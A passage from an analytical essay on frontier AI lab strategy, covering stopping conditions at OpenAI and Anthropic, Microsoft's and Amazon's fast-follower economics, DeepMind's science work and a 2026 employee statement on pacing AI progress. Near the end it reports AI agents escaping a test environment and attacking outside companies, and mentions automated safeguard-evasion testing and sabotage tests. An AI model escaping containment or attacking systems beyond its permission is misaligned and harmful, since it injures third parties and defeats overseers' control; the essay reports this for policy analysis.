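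The reply that the race would continue without any one lab was also weaker in the past than it is now. In 2019 few companies were training large language models. Without the team that trained GPT-3, progress might have been years slower, or another team might have found the same results within months. There is no way to know which. But the reply is stronger now partly because earlier labs, some of them founded for the sake of safety, showed everyone that the race was worth joining.

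### When would they stop?

If a lab pursues the frontier only as a means to safety, there must be conditions under which it would give up its lead. OpenAI's Charter, for example, requires the company to help a rival overtake it in some circumstances, which a lab that wanted the frontier for its own sake would never do. This is the clearest difference between the two positions. To judge whether a company still treats the frontier as a means or has slipped into pursuing it out of habit, outsiders need to know those conditions and be able to tell when they have been met.

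The Charter's condition is hard to check. OpenAI would have to judge which rivals are "value-aligned" and how close they are to AGI. The Charter suggests a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. Anthropic is an obvious candidate because it has the top-ranked model and a founding commitment to safety, but OpenAI is still competing with it. OpenAI may believe that AGI is more than two years away, that Anthropic is not careful enough, or that the clause no longer binds it, and outsiders cannot tell which. In his 2026 principles, Altman promised to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but he neither repeated nor withdrew the clause.

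He instead said he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other labs to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", but he gave no threshold for when this would happen. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI argued in June that no single lab should decide the pace of AI, which passes the question to governments. Not For Private Gain (2026) describes restructuring agreements under which OpenAI must consider only its mission when it makes safety decisions. The agreements also let a committee of the nonprofit require the company to reduce risks, though an outsider can't predict when the committee would step in.

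In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below an acceptable level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included this promise. Anthropic judged for itself what was acceptable, but the promise did not depend on what anyone else was doing. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, citing TIME, reports one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

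The current version sets two conditions under which Anthropic will delay, both for models that could roughly replace its whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress. The first is that Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second is that it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. It will then wait until it is at least as safe as they are. Anthropic would therefore let careful rivals get ahead but not careless ones, as one would expect from a company that wanted the frontier for the sake of safety.

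Neither case covers the situation in most races, where several labs are close together and at least one cannot show that its models are safe. In that situation, Anthropic has promised only to "strongly consider" a pause. Even where a promise applies, it depends on what Anthropic believes about its rivals' unreleased models, and the company admits that it will often lack the information. Amodei's own condition also depends on belief. He wrote that if he and his colleagues ever stopped thinking that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". He may well mean it, but he did not describe the evidence that would change their minds, so others can judge his statement only by their view of his character. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he thinks Amodei wants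 "to keep going full speed ahead".

Anthropic can set checkable goals. In February 2026 it set out to build, by January 2027, a system that would find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding such holes. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that by October the system had matched or beaten the best human entry in all 24 comparisons on biological weapons. Anthropic assessed the result itself, but it had published the test and the deadline in advance, so a sceptic knows what to ask for. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a stopping condition in this form, but one could name a test of whether a model sabotages its developers' work, a failure rate above which the company will not train a larger model, and an outside body to assess the results.

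## The case for staying a few months behind

Executives at Microsoft and Amazon have argued that a company can get what it wants from AI without being among the leaders. It can let others pay to discover what works, build or rent something nearly as good a few months later, and serve the many customers who never needed the best model. A company that does this on purpose is a fast follower. Brin, Zuckerberg and the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic want different things from AI, but they all think a company has to be among the leaders to get them.

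Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who is now chief executive of Microsoft AI, said in an April 2025 interview that Microsoft's strategy was to play "a very tight second", a position he called "off-frontier" (reported in NBC San Diego's *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models*). He argued that building the best model first was very expensive and would duplicate the work of Microsoft's partner OpenAI. If Microsoft waited three to six months, he said, it could build more cheaply and concentrate on particular uses.

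This goal still depends on where competitors are, because a company that wants to stay three to six months behind has to speed up whenever the leaders do. Such a company accepts a larger gap than Kavukcuoglu does and has stopped trying to close it.

Suleyman had little choice at the time. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Microsoft's deal with OpenAI had limited what he could do. He said in the April interview that Microsoft had to become self-sufficient in AI in the long term, so he probably never meant to stay behind permanently.

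### Microsoft after the "tight second"

In November 2025 Microsoft set up a superintelligence team under Suleyman. In Semafor's *Microsoft’s AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played*, the following June, he said that Microsoft had the resources to catch up and that its models matched the state of the art of "just a few months ago". That put Microsoft roughly where a tight second should be, but he now described this as progress towards the front.

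In October, Microsoft's AI chief told staff that a new Microsoft model outperformed OpenAI's with a quarter of the computing power (Ehsan, *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*, 2026). He was comparing base models, which have finished only the first stage of training, and OpenAI's was the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol (凤凰网, *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一*, 2026). A month later, Microsoft was measuring its products against OpenAI's GPT-6 series.

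The Business Engineer, a commentary site, concludes that Microsoft has publicly dropped its "tight-second" doctrine of staying a few months behind the frontier. It quotes a memo in which chief executive Satya Nadella called progress on models "more critical than ever" to the company's next decade.

Nadella nevertheless argues that most companies, including Microsoft, don't need to own the leading model. In a June 2026 essay, reposted in Climateer Invest's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026), he wrote that the real opportunity was "not in picking the best model". He argued that a company should instead build its own tests, training tasks and store of knowledge around whatever model it uses, so that it can replace the model without losing what it has learned.

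In a July post, he turned to cost. State of AI's *Microsoft Is Reducing Its Dependence on Frontier Models* (2026) summarises his argument: AI is the first software with a real cost for each use, so companies will compete on how cheaply they can deliver a given result. Suleyman's *Optimizing the frontier* (2026), published the same month, likewise advised companies to weigh performance against cost and "pick a point on the curve". This goal differs from being a tight second, since a company can deliver a result cheaply whether the best model is three months ahead or three years.

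### Amazon's two answers

On Amazon's July 2026 earnings call, a J.P. Morgan analyst asked whether the company needed a leading model of its own. Chief executive Andy Jassy replied that Amazon could have "a wildly successful business" without one because "there is not going to be one model to rule the world", according to VectorShift's transcript. He expected models to keep overtaking one another and many to be about equally capable, so companies building important applications would want access to all of them. Amazon could provide that access through Bedrock, its service for renting models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and others. Customers had spent more on Bedrock in that quarter than in all previous quarters combined.

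Jassy then said that Amazon was building a frontier model anyway, for reasons of cost and control that don't require the model to be the best. He predicted that within a few years at least half a dozen models would be comparably good and that "one of them will be ours". MBI Deep Dives suspects that he means something looser by "frontier" than most people do. If six models can count as frontier models, a company can build one of them and still be a follower.

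Amazon's earlier models had not brought it to the frontier. In December, Amazon (2025) had announced four new Nova models as frontier models. By the week of the call, it was winding down most of the Nova line, including Premier, Omni, the video generator Reel and the image generator Canvas, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models*. Amazon had also cut jobs in its artificial general intelligence division and closed the AGI Lab, a research group launched in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Mounts AI Reorganization Following Layoffs*. It was moving people and compute to a single frontier effort under the researcher Pieter Abbeel. *Amazon overhauls AI strategy, phasing out select Nova models*, citing Business Insider, reports that frontier research had become a top priority for Amazon that year.

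Amazon unveiled Ergo in December 2026. It is a large model, with 1.1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and it is open-weight, so customers can modify it and build it into their own products. In *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet*, Herrera (2026) reports that, according to Amazon, Ergo ranks first or second on several benchmarks and runs twice as fast as comparable models. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at Forrester, told Herrera that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone". Amazon had spent a year calling its models frontier models, but it was selling Ergo on speed and price.

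### Cheaper training

A lab at the frontier pays for the designs that fail as well as the ones that work. In an invented example, a lab tries five designs at $200 million each, finds that one works, and spends $1 billion training a full-sized model, for a total of $2 billion. A follower that learns which design worked, from a published paper or a newly hired engineer, can skip the experiments. If better chips and methods have since cut the cost of the final run by a fifth, the follower pays $800 million, or 40% of what the leader paid.

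Distillation saves even more. A developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, so it benefits from the other lab's work without learning how that lab did it. Semafor says Chinese firms such as DeepSeek have made free versions of American frontier models this way. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* promises that Microsoft doesn't distil from other labs. But in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Nadella said that some of Microsoft's performance gains come from a form of distillation that uses OpenAI's technology, to which Microsoft has rights until 2032.

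Waiting has a cost too, because the follower loses sales to companies with better models. Let *s*(*L*) be what a company saves by staying *L* months behind, and *r*(*L*) the profit it gives up. It does best at the lag where one more month would add as much to the loss as to the saving:

*s*′(*L*) = *r*′(*L*).

Most of the saving from staying behind probably comes early, since word of a successful method spreads within months, while the losses keep growing. Suleyman's figure of three to six months is in effect a guess at when further delay starts to lose more than it saves. The right lag may be a few weeks for a coding agent and a year for software that summarises emails.

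### Customers who need a good enough model

Nadella's favourite example is an agent that Microsoft demonstrated for Land O'Lakes, an American dairy cooperative. In that demonstration, a model with 5 billion parameters achieved the same outcome as one with 500 billion. "Why would I not use that?" he asked. Microsoft has applied the same reasoning to its own products. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI’s and Anthropic’s AI models* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company was worried about the cost of the best outside models and was moving Excel and Outlook prompts to its own models. According to Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel*, its Excel model performs on par with GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks.

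In *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), Microsoft AI reports that its coding model MAI Code 2 delivers 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for 5% of the price. If "performance" means the share of tasks completed, and Opus completes 80 tasks out of 100 at $10 per attempt, then MAI Code 2 would complete about 77 at 50 cents per attempt. A customer could pay $1,000 for 80 finished tasks or $50 for 77, so the last three would cost roughly $300 each. A bank repairing a security flaw would gladly pay that, but a shop tidying its stock list would not.

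The customer can do better still by giving every task to the cheap model first and sending only the 23 failures to Opus. This costs about $280 and completes at least as many tasks as Opus alone, but it works only if somebody can tell which attempts failed. A programmer can run tests on code, but a lawyer may not notice for months that a summary left out an important clause.

Microsoft and Amazon both want to do this routing for their customers. Nadella said that training models to choose automatically among other models was one of Microsoft's biggest pieces of work. *Microsoft AI bets on cheap specialist models instead of chasing the frontier* (Kobsik, 2026) reports Suleyman's statement that a small Microsoft model beat Anthropic's Mythos by 12 percentage points on a security benchmark at half the cost. But the small model ran inside a system that sends hard tasks to OpenAI's reasoning models,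 so Microsoft's savings on the easy tasks depended on another company having built a model for the hard ones.

Apple relies on this argument more than Microsoft or Amazon does. It sells devices, and a model behind the frontier can easily handle most of what people ask of a phone. MBI Deep Dives considers Apple clearly outside the frontier race. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple would build its next generation of models on Gemini.

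Chinese open-weight developers put pressure on everyone's prices. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with suitable chips can run it, and rival hosts can undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of computing. Amazon offers Chinese models through its cloud and is also pitching Ergo to customers who want an open model that isn't Chinese. This is a problem for the American followers, because a model nearly as good as the best for a twentieth of the price looks like a bargain compared with Opus, but much less of one compared with a free model of similar quality.

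### Selling compute to the leaders

Amazon can also make money from the race without winning it. Jassy told investors that Amazon's servers take a little less than three years to pay for themselves and last at least five or six, and that customers now commit to most of its AI capacity for at least five years. If those customers pay, Amazon will recover its money well before the contracts end. *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division had an operating margin of 39.4% that quarter. Anthropic and OpenAI have made large commitments to use Amazon's own AI chips.

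Staying out of the race this way is still expensive. The $220 billion in Gerut's title is Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026, more than Alphabet planned to spend on AI. A follower of this kind saves on research but still has to build the data centres. It is betting that demand for compute will last. MBI Deep Dives warns that so much new capacity is due within two years that the business may soon look less easy.

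### Owning a share of the leaders

Microsoft and Amazon have each invested heavily in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, points out that these investments make it easier for their chief executives to be relaxed about letting others lead. Amazon's non-operating income for the quarter was $53.4 billion, almost twice what it earned from its own operations, and came mainly from its investments in Anthropic. 凤凰网 reports that Microsoft's share of OpenAI may be worth more than $100 billion.

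Amazon and Microsoft have in effect paid other people to pursue the frontier for them, so we can learn little from their success about how a follower would do without such investments. Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft is an operating company and that "investment is just more of an accident". Jassy could add that any business can rent the same models through Bedrock without owning a share in a lab. These are good answers for a company that only uses AI, but not for a lab that develops it.

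The labs also couldn't all take Suleyman's advice, because if they all waited six months for someone else to go first, there would be nobody to follow. The strategy suits companies with income from another business, as long as a few others are willing to lead, and several currently are.

### Suppliers who are also rivals

Microsoft added OpenAI to its list of competitors in 2024, while still building OpenAI's models into its products. Anthropic then overtook Microsoft in coding. Microsoft had been early with GitHub Copilot, which began by completing lines of code, but its CEO, Satya Nadella, conceded that Anthropic "showed up with a model" and a different approach, in which an agent carries out whole tasks. Some Microsoft employees began to prefer Anthropic's Claude Code. Semafor reports that Microsoft told employees in some divisions it would cut off their access, partly to save money and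 partly to make them use and improve Copilot.

Microsoft also depends on the labs as customers. MBI Deep Dives found in Microsoft's filings that OpenAI accounted for $24.1 billion of the company's revenue in the financial year to June 2026, equal to nearly a quarter of sales at Azure, its cloud business. Nadella said Microsoft does not allocate all its compute to a single customer partly because he expects OpenAI and Anthropic to build their own data centres over time.

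Nadella's answer to dependence is to make every model replaceable. Microsoft told investors in July that it was keeping the harness, context and memory of its AI systems separate from any one family of models. Under the demanding test Nadella proposes, a company's results should keep improving even after it removes any given model. According to Silicon Canals, he presented this as a matter of cost, resilience and continuity, not as a break with OpenAI or Anthropic.

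Replaceable models protect a company if one supplier raises its prices while others offer something comparable. They help much less if all the leading labs withhold their best models at once, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in spring 2026. Replacing a model may also be harder than Nadella suggests. He assured Stratechery's interviewer that customers could use various models in Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft office agent developed with Anthropic, but the interviewer later found that Microsoft's documentation still described it as using Anthropic's models. State of AI also points out that a business that takes Nadella's advice and builds everything on Microsoft's tools depends on Microsoft instead of a lab.

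### If the leaders pull away

The greatest risk for followers is a lead that compounds, especially if the leaders keep their best systems private, so that followers can't copy or rent them. MBI Deep Dives also expects the frontier to make new products possible, but only for companies already there.

Suleyman told Semafor that he had watched companies rise and fall for years while progress continued regardless of who was leading. He also estimated that less than 1% of the world uses coding and reasoning models, which leaves plenty of customers for a latecomer. Nadella thinks that a company's knowledge of its own work compounds, and that companies that start gathering it early will keep their advantage whatever new models can do. That is plausible if models improve modestly, but a far more capable model might learn in a week what a company had spent years teaching its old one.

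Microsoft and Amazon have also kept the option of trying to lead if following stops working. Microsoft is training large models of its own, and Amazon has concentrated its researchers on a single frontier effort. Keeping that option open can hurt short-term results. In January 2026, Azure's growth came in slightly below expectations after Microsoft had set aside more compute for its own research and applications. Nadella told Stratechery that investors were right to ask what he had done for them that quarter, but that he also had to think about the company ten quarters ahead.

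## The case for giving science its own place

Ten quarters is a long time for an investor, but some research takes decades to make money and some never does. Demis Hassabis thinks an AI company should do such research anyway. In Fortune's interview *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), he recalled that DeepMind set out in 2010 to build general intelligence first and then apply it to other problems, above all scientific ones. He sold the company to Google four years later because Google had the computing power to reach that goal sooner.

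Two arguments support keeping science as an aim of its own, and a lab can accept either without the other. The first is that scientific knowledge is worth having whether or not it helps the lab's rank. A lab that believes this will keep some people and chips working on a disease even when moving them to its flagship model would help it compete more. The second is that exploratory research produces the ideas behind later frontier models, so a lab that gives it up will eventually have nothing new to scale up. A lab that accepts only this second argument values science as a means to better models, and would drop a malaria project once it was sure the work would never help improve a general model.

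Hassabis holds both beliefs, and he also wants to lead. Seven months before Kavukcuoglu's interview, he told Fortune that distribution and marketing were necessary but "none of it matters if your models aren't best in class". His reason was that scientific tools are expensive to create, Google gives some of them away, and its commercial success has to pay for them. When he handed over the running of DeepMind in August, he told staff in a message Google published that he had always believed the most important application of AI should be improving human health.

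### AlphaFold

Hassabis's standard example is AlphaFold. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Biologists had been trying for 50 years to work out the shape from the sequence of amino acids alone. AlphaFold does this accurately enough to be useful, and fast enough that DeepMind ran it on all of the about 200 million proteins then known to science. DeepMind put the results in a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute. He says that more than 3 million researchers use AlphaFold.

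AlphaFold can't write code or answer history questions, so it would score close to zero on any capability index. A manager who ranked projects by what they would add to the company's best general model would have struggled to justify AlphaFold. Hassabis credits Google and its parent company, Alphabet, with giving his team the money and time to work on such a deep problem.

We can't be sure that a lab racing for the best general model would have refused to fund AlphaFold. DeepMind began the project before that race existed, and a manager who cared only about leading the race might have backed it for the publicity or to attract recruits. The work also led to Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that Alphabet spun out and Hassabis runs. By early 2026 it had about 17 drug programmes under way, with Eli Lilly and Novartis as partners. But nobody could have counted on a Nobel Prize or a drug company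 when AlphaFold started, so it needed a sponsor who would have been content with the protein structures alone.

### Betting on more than text and code

Hassabis also doubts that the fastest way to top today's rankings will lead to general intelligence. In June 2026 an interviewer asked him whether text-based models such as Anthropic's Mythos would reach it by improving themselves. He replied that DeepMind's approach had always been "to bet on multiple things and push them as hard as possible", according to the transcript, *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis Says Google’s Still Winning AI Talent* (2026). One of those bets is video. Google markets Gemini Omni as a way to turn home videos into surreal ones, but Semafor reports that Hassabis sees it as a step towards models that understand the world. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, is already testing models that let a car simulate dangerous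 situations before it encounters them.

Demis Hassabis has proposed testing whether a model could rediscover relativity from only the evidence Einstein had, which Albergotti (2026) describes as the Einstein test in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*. Today's models would probably fail. Hassabis also acknowledges, according to Kantrowitz in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, that nobody has worked out how to make a model keep learning after its training ends. If scaling up existing methods won't close such gaps, a lab needs people who are trying other approaches. In a podcast transcribed by Versolexis, Hassabis predicted that labs able to invent new algorithms would gain a growing advantage as the industry exhausted its current ideas.

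Yann LeCun goes much further. He won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and helped shape Meta's AI research before he left in late 2025. He considers large language models (LLMs), which learn mostly by predicting text, a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence, and The Decoder quotes him as calling Meta's new recruits "completely LLM-pilled". He also objected to the company's new reporting structure, arguing that nobody should tell a researcher what to do. A lab with a single goal tends to cause disagreements about science and about freedom at the same time. If the managers have already decided which technology leads to the frontier, a senior scientist who thinks they are wrong has little left to do there.

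His new company, AMI Labs, is building "world models", which predict what will happen after an action. The method he developed at Meta, called JEPA, doesn't try to predict every pixel of the next video frame. It turns the current scene into a compact description *s* and learns a function *P* that predicts the description that will follow an action *a*:

*ŝ* = *P*(*s*, *a*).

If you push a glass off a table, it is useful to predict that it will break, but you don't need to predict where each fragment will land. A machine with a good *P* can plan by trying many actions in its model and choosing the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. LeCun told MIT Technology Review that LLMs cannot predict the consequences of their actions, and that this is why we have no household robot as agile as a cat. He expects human-level AI eventually, but not from LLMs and not within two years.

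LLM-based systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so the approach has already gone far, even if it eventually stalls. These proofs don't settle the question about robots, because a theorem can be stated and checked entirely in symbols. Even a lab that gives LeCun's view only a one-in-ten chance has a reason to keep a small team working on world models, as Google does.

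LeCun's departure can also support the opposite conclusion, that perhaps a frontier lab should concentrate on its models and buy new ideas later, as Google did with DeepMind. By April 2026 AMI Labs had raised more than $1 billion, according to Brown University (2026), so his research survived outside the frontier lab that had lost interest in it. Similarly, Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat set up a public benefit corporation to speed up discoveries in machine learning, science and engineering, with Google as a founding investor.

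But buying later has become expensive. Google paid about $500 million for DeepMind when it was four years old. Smith (2025) reports that LeCun was seeking a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion for AMI Labs before it launched. A separate company also has far less compute. By April, AMI Labs had raised about 0.5% as much as Alphabet planned to spend on AI in 2026. That may be enough to test a new method on small models, but probably not to find out whether it beats LLMs at full size.

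### Where the transformer and reinforcement learning came from

Hassabis often says that about 90% of the breakthroughs behind modern AI came from DeepMind or Google Brain, the Google research group that merged with DeepMind in 2023. Nobody can count breakthroughs that precisely, but his two usual examples, the transformer and reinforcement learning, are good tests of the claim that exploratory research contributes to later advances at the frontier.

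Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. It learns which words in a passage bear on which others, and it handles all the words in parallel, which made it practical to train on enormous amounts of text. Its inventors tested it on machine translation, for which Google already had a popular product. So the transformer shows the value of letting researchers try new designs, but it is weaker evidence for the value of research with no foreseeable use.

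Google also failed to get the most out of the transformer. 虎嗅网's *DeepMind往事* (2026), which draws on a biography of Hassabis, says he thought little of language models while Ilya Sutskever, at OpenAI, bet on the transformer. OpenAI then surprised Google with ChatGPT in November 2022. Google's broad research programme had produced the transformer, but OpenAI, a smaller lab making a more concentrated bet, used it to reach the frontier.

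A lab that cares only about rank has little reason to pay for an idea that it will publish and every lab will adopt, because the idea would raise the best score along with the lab's own and leave it no closer to the front. Even a lab that cares about profit may not pay. Suppose a project costs $1 billion and has a 10% chance of producing an idea worth $4 billion to each of five labs. The expected gain is $400 million for each lab and $2 billion for all five. Each lab would leave the project to the others, and nobody would do it. A lab can improve its own odds by keeping its discoveries secret, but then the rest of the world gets less from them.

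Reinforcement learning is better evidence for patience. A program trained this way improves by trial and error, with rewards for good results. DeepMind spent years applying the method to games, first with DQN, which learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen, and then with AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at Go in 2016. OpenAI later needed reinforcement learning to make its language models helpful, though the work on games had looked like a detour when language models took off. People compared a model's answers, and the developers rewarded it for the kind people preferred. Labs now also use reinforcement learning to train models to reason and write code. The benefit took years to arrive, and it came in a field the Atari researchers had not been aiming at. Kavukcuoglu was one of those researchers, and in his August message, Pichai credits him with leading the way on DQN.

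Neither example does much to justify a project like AlphaFold, because both were research on AI itself. They give a lab that wants to lead in ten years a reason to protect people with unfashionable ideas about algorithms, but a much weaker reason to employ structural biologists. Albergotti describes DeepMind's games as a ladder towards protein folding, but there is little evidence yet that work on protein folding leads to better general models. A lab's main reason to work on proteins therefore has to be the benefit to biology and medicine.

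### General models that do science

By late 2026 a defender of pursuing only the frontier could answer that building the best general model was the best way to do science. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). By contrast, DeepMind had needed a specialist team and several years to solve one problem with AlphaFold.

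Google DeepMind followed in December with a result about how numbers factorise. Ordinary whole numbers break into primes in only one way. This stops being true if we also allow multiples of √−5, since 6 is then both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Mathematicians call such an enlarged system a quadratic field, and a finite group called the class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails in it. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra made a prediction about the class groups of quadratic fields built from square roots of negative numbers, up to some size *X*. They predicted that, for any odd prime ℓ, the average number of elements in each group whose ℓth power is the identity approaches exactly 2 as *X* grows.

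Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn proved this for ℓ = 3 in 1971. For ℓ = 5, mathematicians had until now been unable to show that the average stays finite. The best upper bound on the total count, from 2000, grew slightly faster than *X*^(5/4), while the number of fields grows only in proportion to *X*. The new proof shows that the average for ℓ = 5 is exactly 2. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) reports that two teams of AI agents, both running on an internal version of Gemini 4, found the proof with one human collaborator, the mathematician Carlo Pagano. One of the agent systems also wrote the main theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

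These results greatly weaken the claim that a lab has to choose between general models and important science. They also change what we can conclude from AlphaFold. In 2018 a lab had to build a dedicated system to solve a famous scientific problem, but in 2026 it can first try its existing general model, which will be enough for many problems in mathematics.

Someone still has to decide to use the model for science. DeepMind built agent systems around Gemini and brought in a number theorist, and OpenAI spent compute on thousands of problems that no customer had asked it to solve. A lab that pursues only the capability frontier has a reason to do this work as long as famous theorems impress people and show what its models can do. Once every leading model can prove such theorems, the lab would have reason to move its chips to whatever impresses people next, even if the remaining problems matter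 more.

### Trials and laboratory data

Much of science also depends on things that no model can work out by reasoning alone. Hassabis says that developing a drug takes ten years on average, costs billions of dollars and fails about nine times in ten, and that knowing a protein's structure is only a small part of the work. Isomorphic does most of its searching by computer, but it still has to check the results in a laboratory and then in human trials.

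Suppose that designing a drug takes four of the ten years and testing takes six. A model that made design instantaneous would save four years, and faster design could never save more than that. A better model could still help by choosing better candidates. If one drug in five succeeded instead of one in ten, a company would need to test half as many candidates per success, on average. But developers would have to train the model on what makes drugs fail in the human body, and much of that information comes from earlier trials. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

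The Wall Street Journal's *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* (2026) attributes investors' optimism to the tech industry's recent history, which has led them to hope that stronger models will solve intractable problems. That hasn't happened yet in drug development. A lab that took human health seriously as an aim would therefore spend money on laboratories, measurements and trials, even though these would do almost nothing for its position on a capability index.

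### Solving problems without understanding them

Even in mathematics, which needs no laboratory, people want more than answers. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) shared on his blog in the post *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medalists accepted that LLMs can now solve major open problems, but objected to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only a tool and a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

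第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) explains that a solution to a famous problem usually meant somebody had found a new method or concept. Other mathematicians then gave talks about it, simplified it and eventually taught it to students. The number of solved problems was a fair measure of progress as long as solutions brought new ideas that others went on to explain and teach. A company that pursues solutions directly can raise that number without any of this happening. The Fields medallists complained that companies had announced some results too hastily to draw out the new ideas or cite earlier work properly. They also worried about students, who become mathematicians partly by working on problems that a machine could now solve for them.

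The history of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture supports their view. After the case ℓ = 3 was proved in 1971, Manjul Bhargava found a much clearer geometric explanation of the proof, using cubes with numbers at their corners. 新智元 describes the new proof for ℓ = 5 as breaking the problem into a pair of cubes. If that description is fair, mathematicians' efforts to understand the ℓ = 3 proof helped Gemini find the one for ℓ = 5.

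Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works on AI at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the objections "will not age well". He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding has always changed. For example, mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, though it fills thousands of pages that no single mathematician can fully absorb. He expects communities of mathematicians to interpret AI's proofs together. Mathematicians advising OpenAI seem to agree that much of the work comes after the proofs are produced. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they called the October release "the beginning, not the completion".

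Nguyen may well be right that people can digest these proofs, but somebody has to pay them to do it. A lab gains attention when it announces a proof, but very little from the years of simplifying and teaching that follow. A lab that cared about mathematics for its own sake could still fund that work, or announce proofs more slowly to give others time.

### What it would cost

A lab can't pursue every kind of science at full strength. Hassabis merged DeepMind with Google Brain partly because even Google lacked the compute for two frontier projects. But the share of compute reserved for science can be small. If a lab reserves 5% of its chips, a training run that would have taken 90 days takes about 95. That delay would matter little to a lab that only wants to stay close to the best, though a lab that puts the frontier strictly first would refuse it.

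A lab can divide its chips between science and frontier models more easily than it can divide its researchers. Someone who can lead a project on proteins can often lead part of Gemini too, and finding such a person is much harder than finding 5% of a data centre.

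## The case for slowing the frontier itself

A lab that sets aside chips for science slows its own models by a few days. During 2026, many people inside the labs came to want all the labs to slow down together. They think AI is improving faster than anyone can learn to control it, so they no longer see faster progress at the frontier as a success, even when their own company is leading.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which AI's capabilities might outrun people's ability to understand or control it. The world might then need "the option to buy time", but every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody could deliberately slow the whole field. They asked the US government to support international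 work on the technical and political tools the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signatories asked for the ability to slow down but did not say when anyone should use it. That omission probably made it easier for people with different worries to sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and thought coordination was necessary for survival. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, wrote more mildly that society might not be ready for the pace of progress. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted to help establish "common knowledge" that the labs might need to coordinate. Common knowledge matters because a manager who would like to slow down may say nothing if he assumes his rivals would never agree.

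Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But the signatories' premise is partly a forecast. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues agree that AI research is rapidly becoming automated, but are less sure how much this will speed up progress.

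### Plans from Amodei and Hassabis

Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were still too weak to learn much from. In his September 2026 essay, he gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, OpenAI had disclosed in July that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

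He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
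3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

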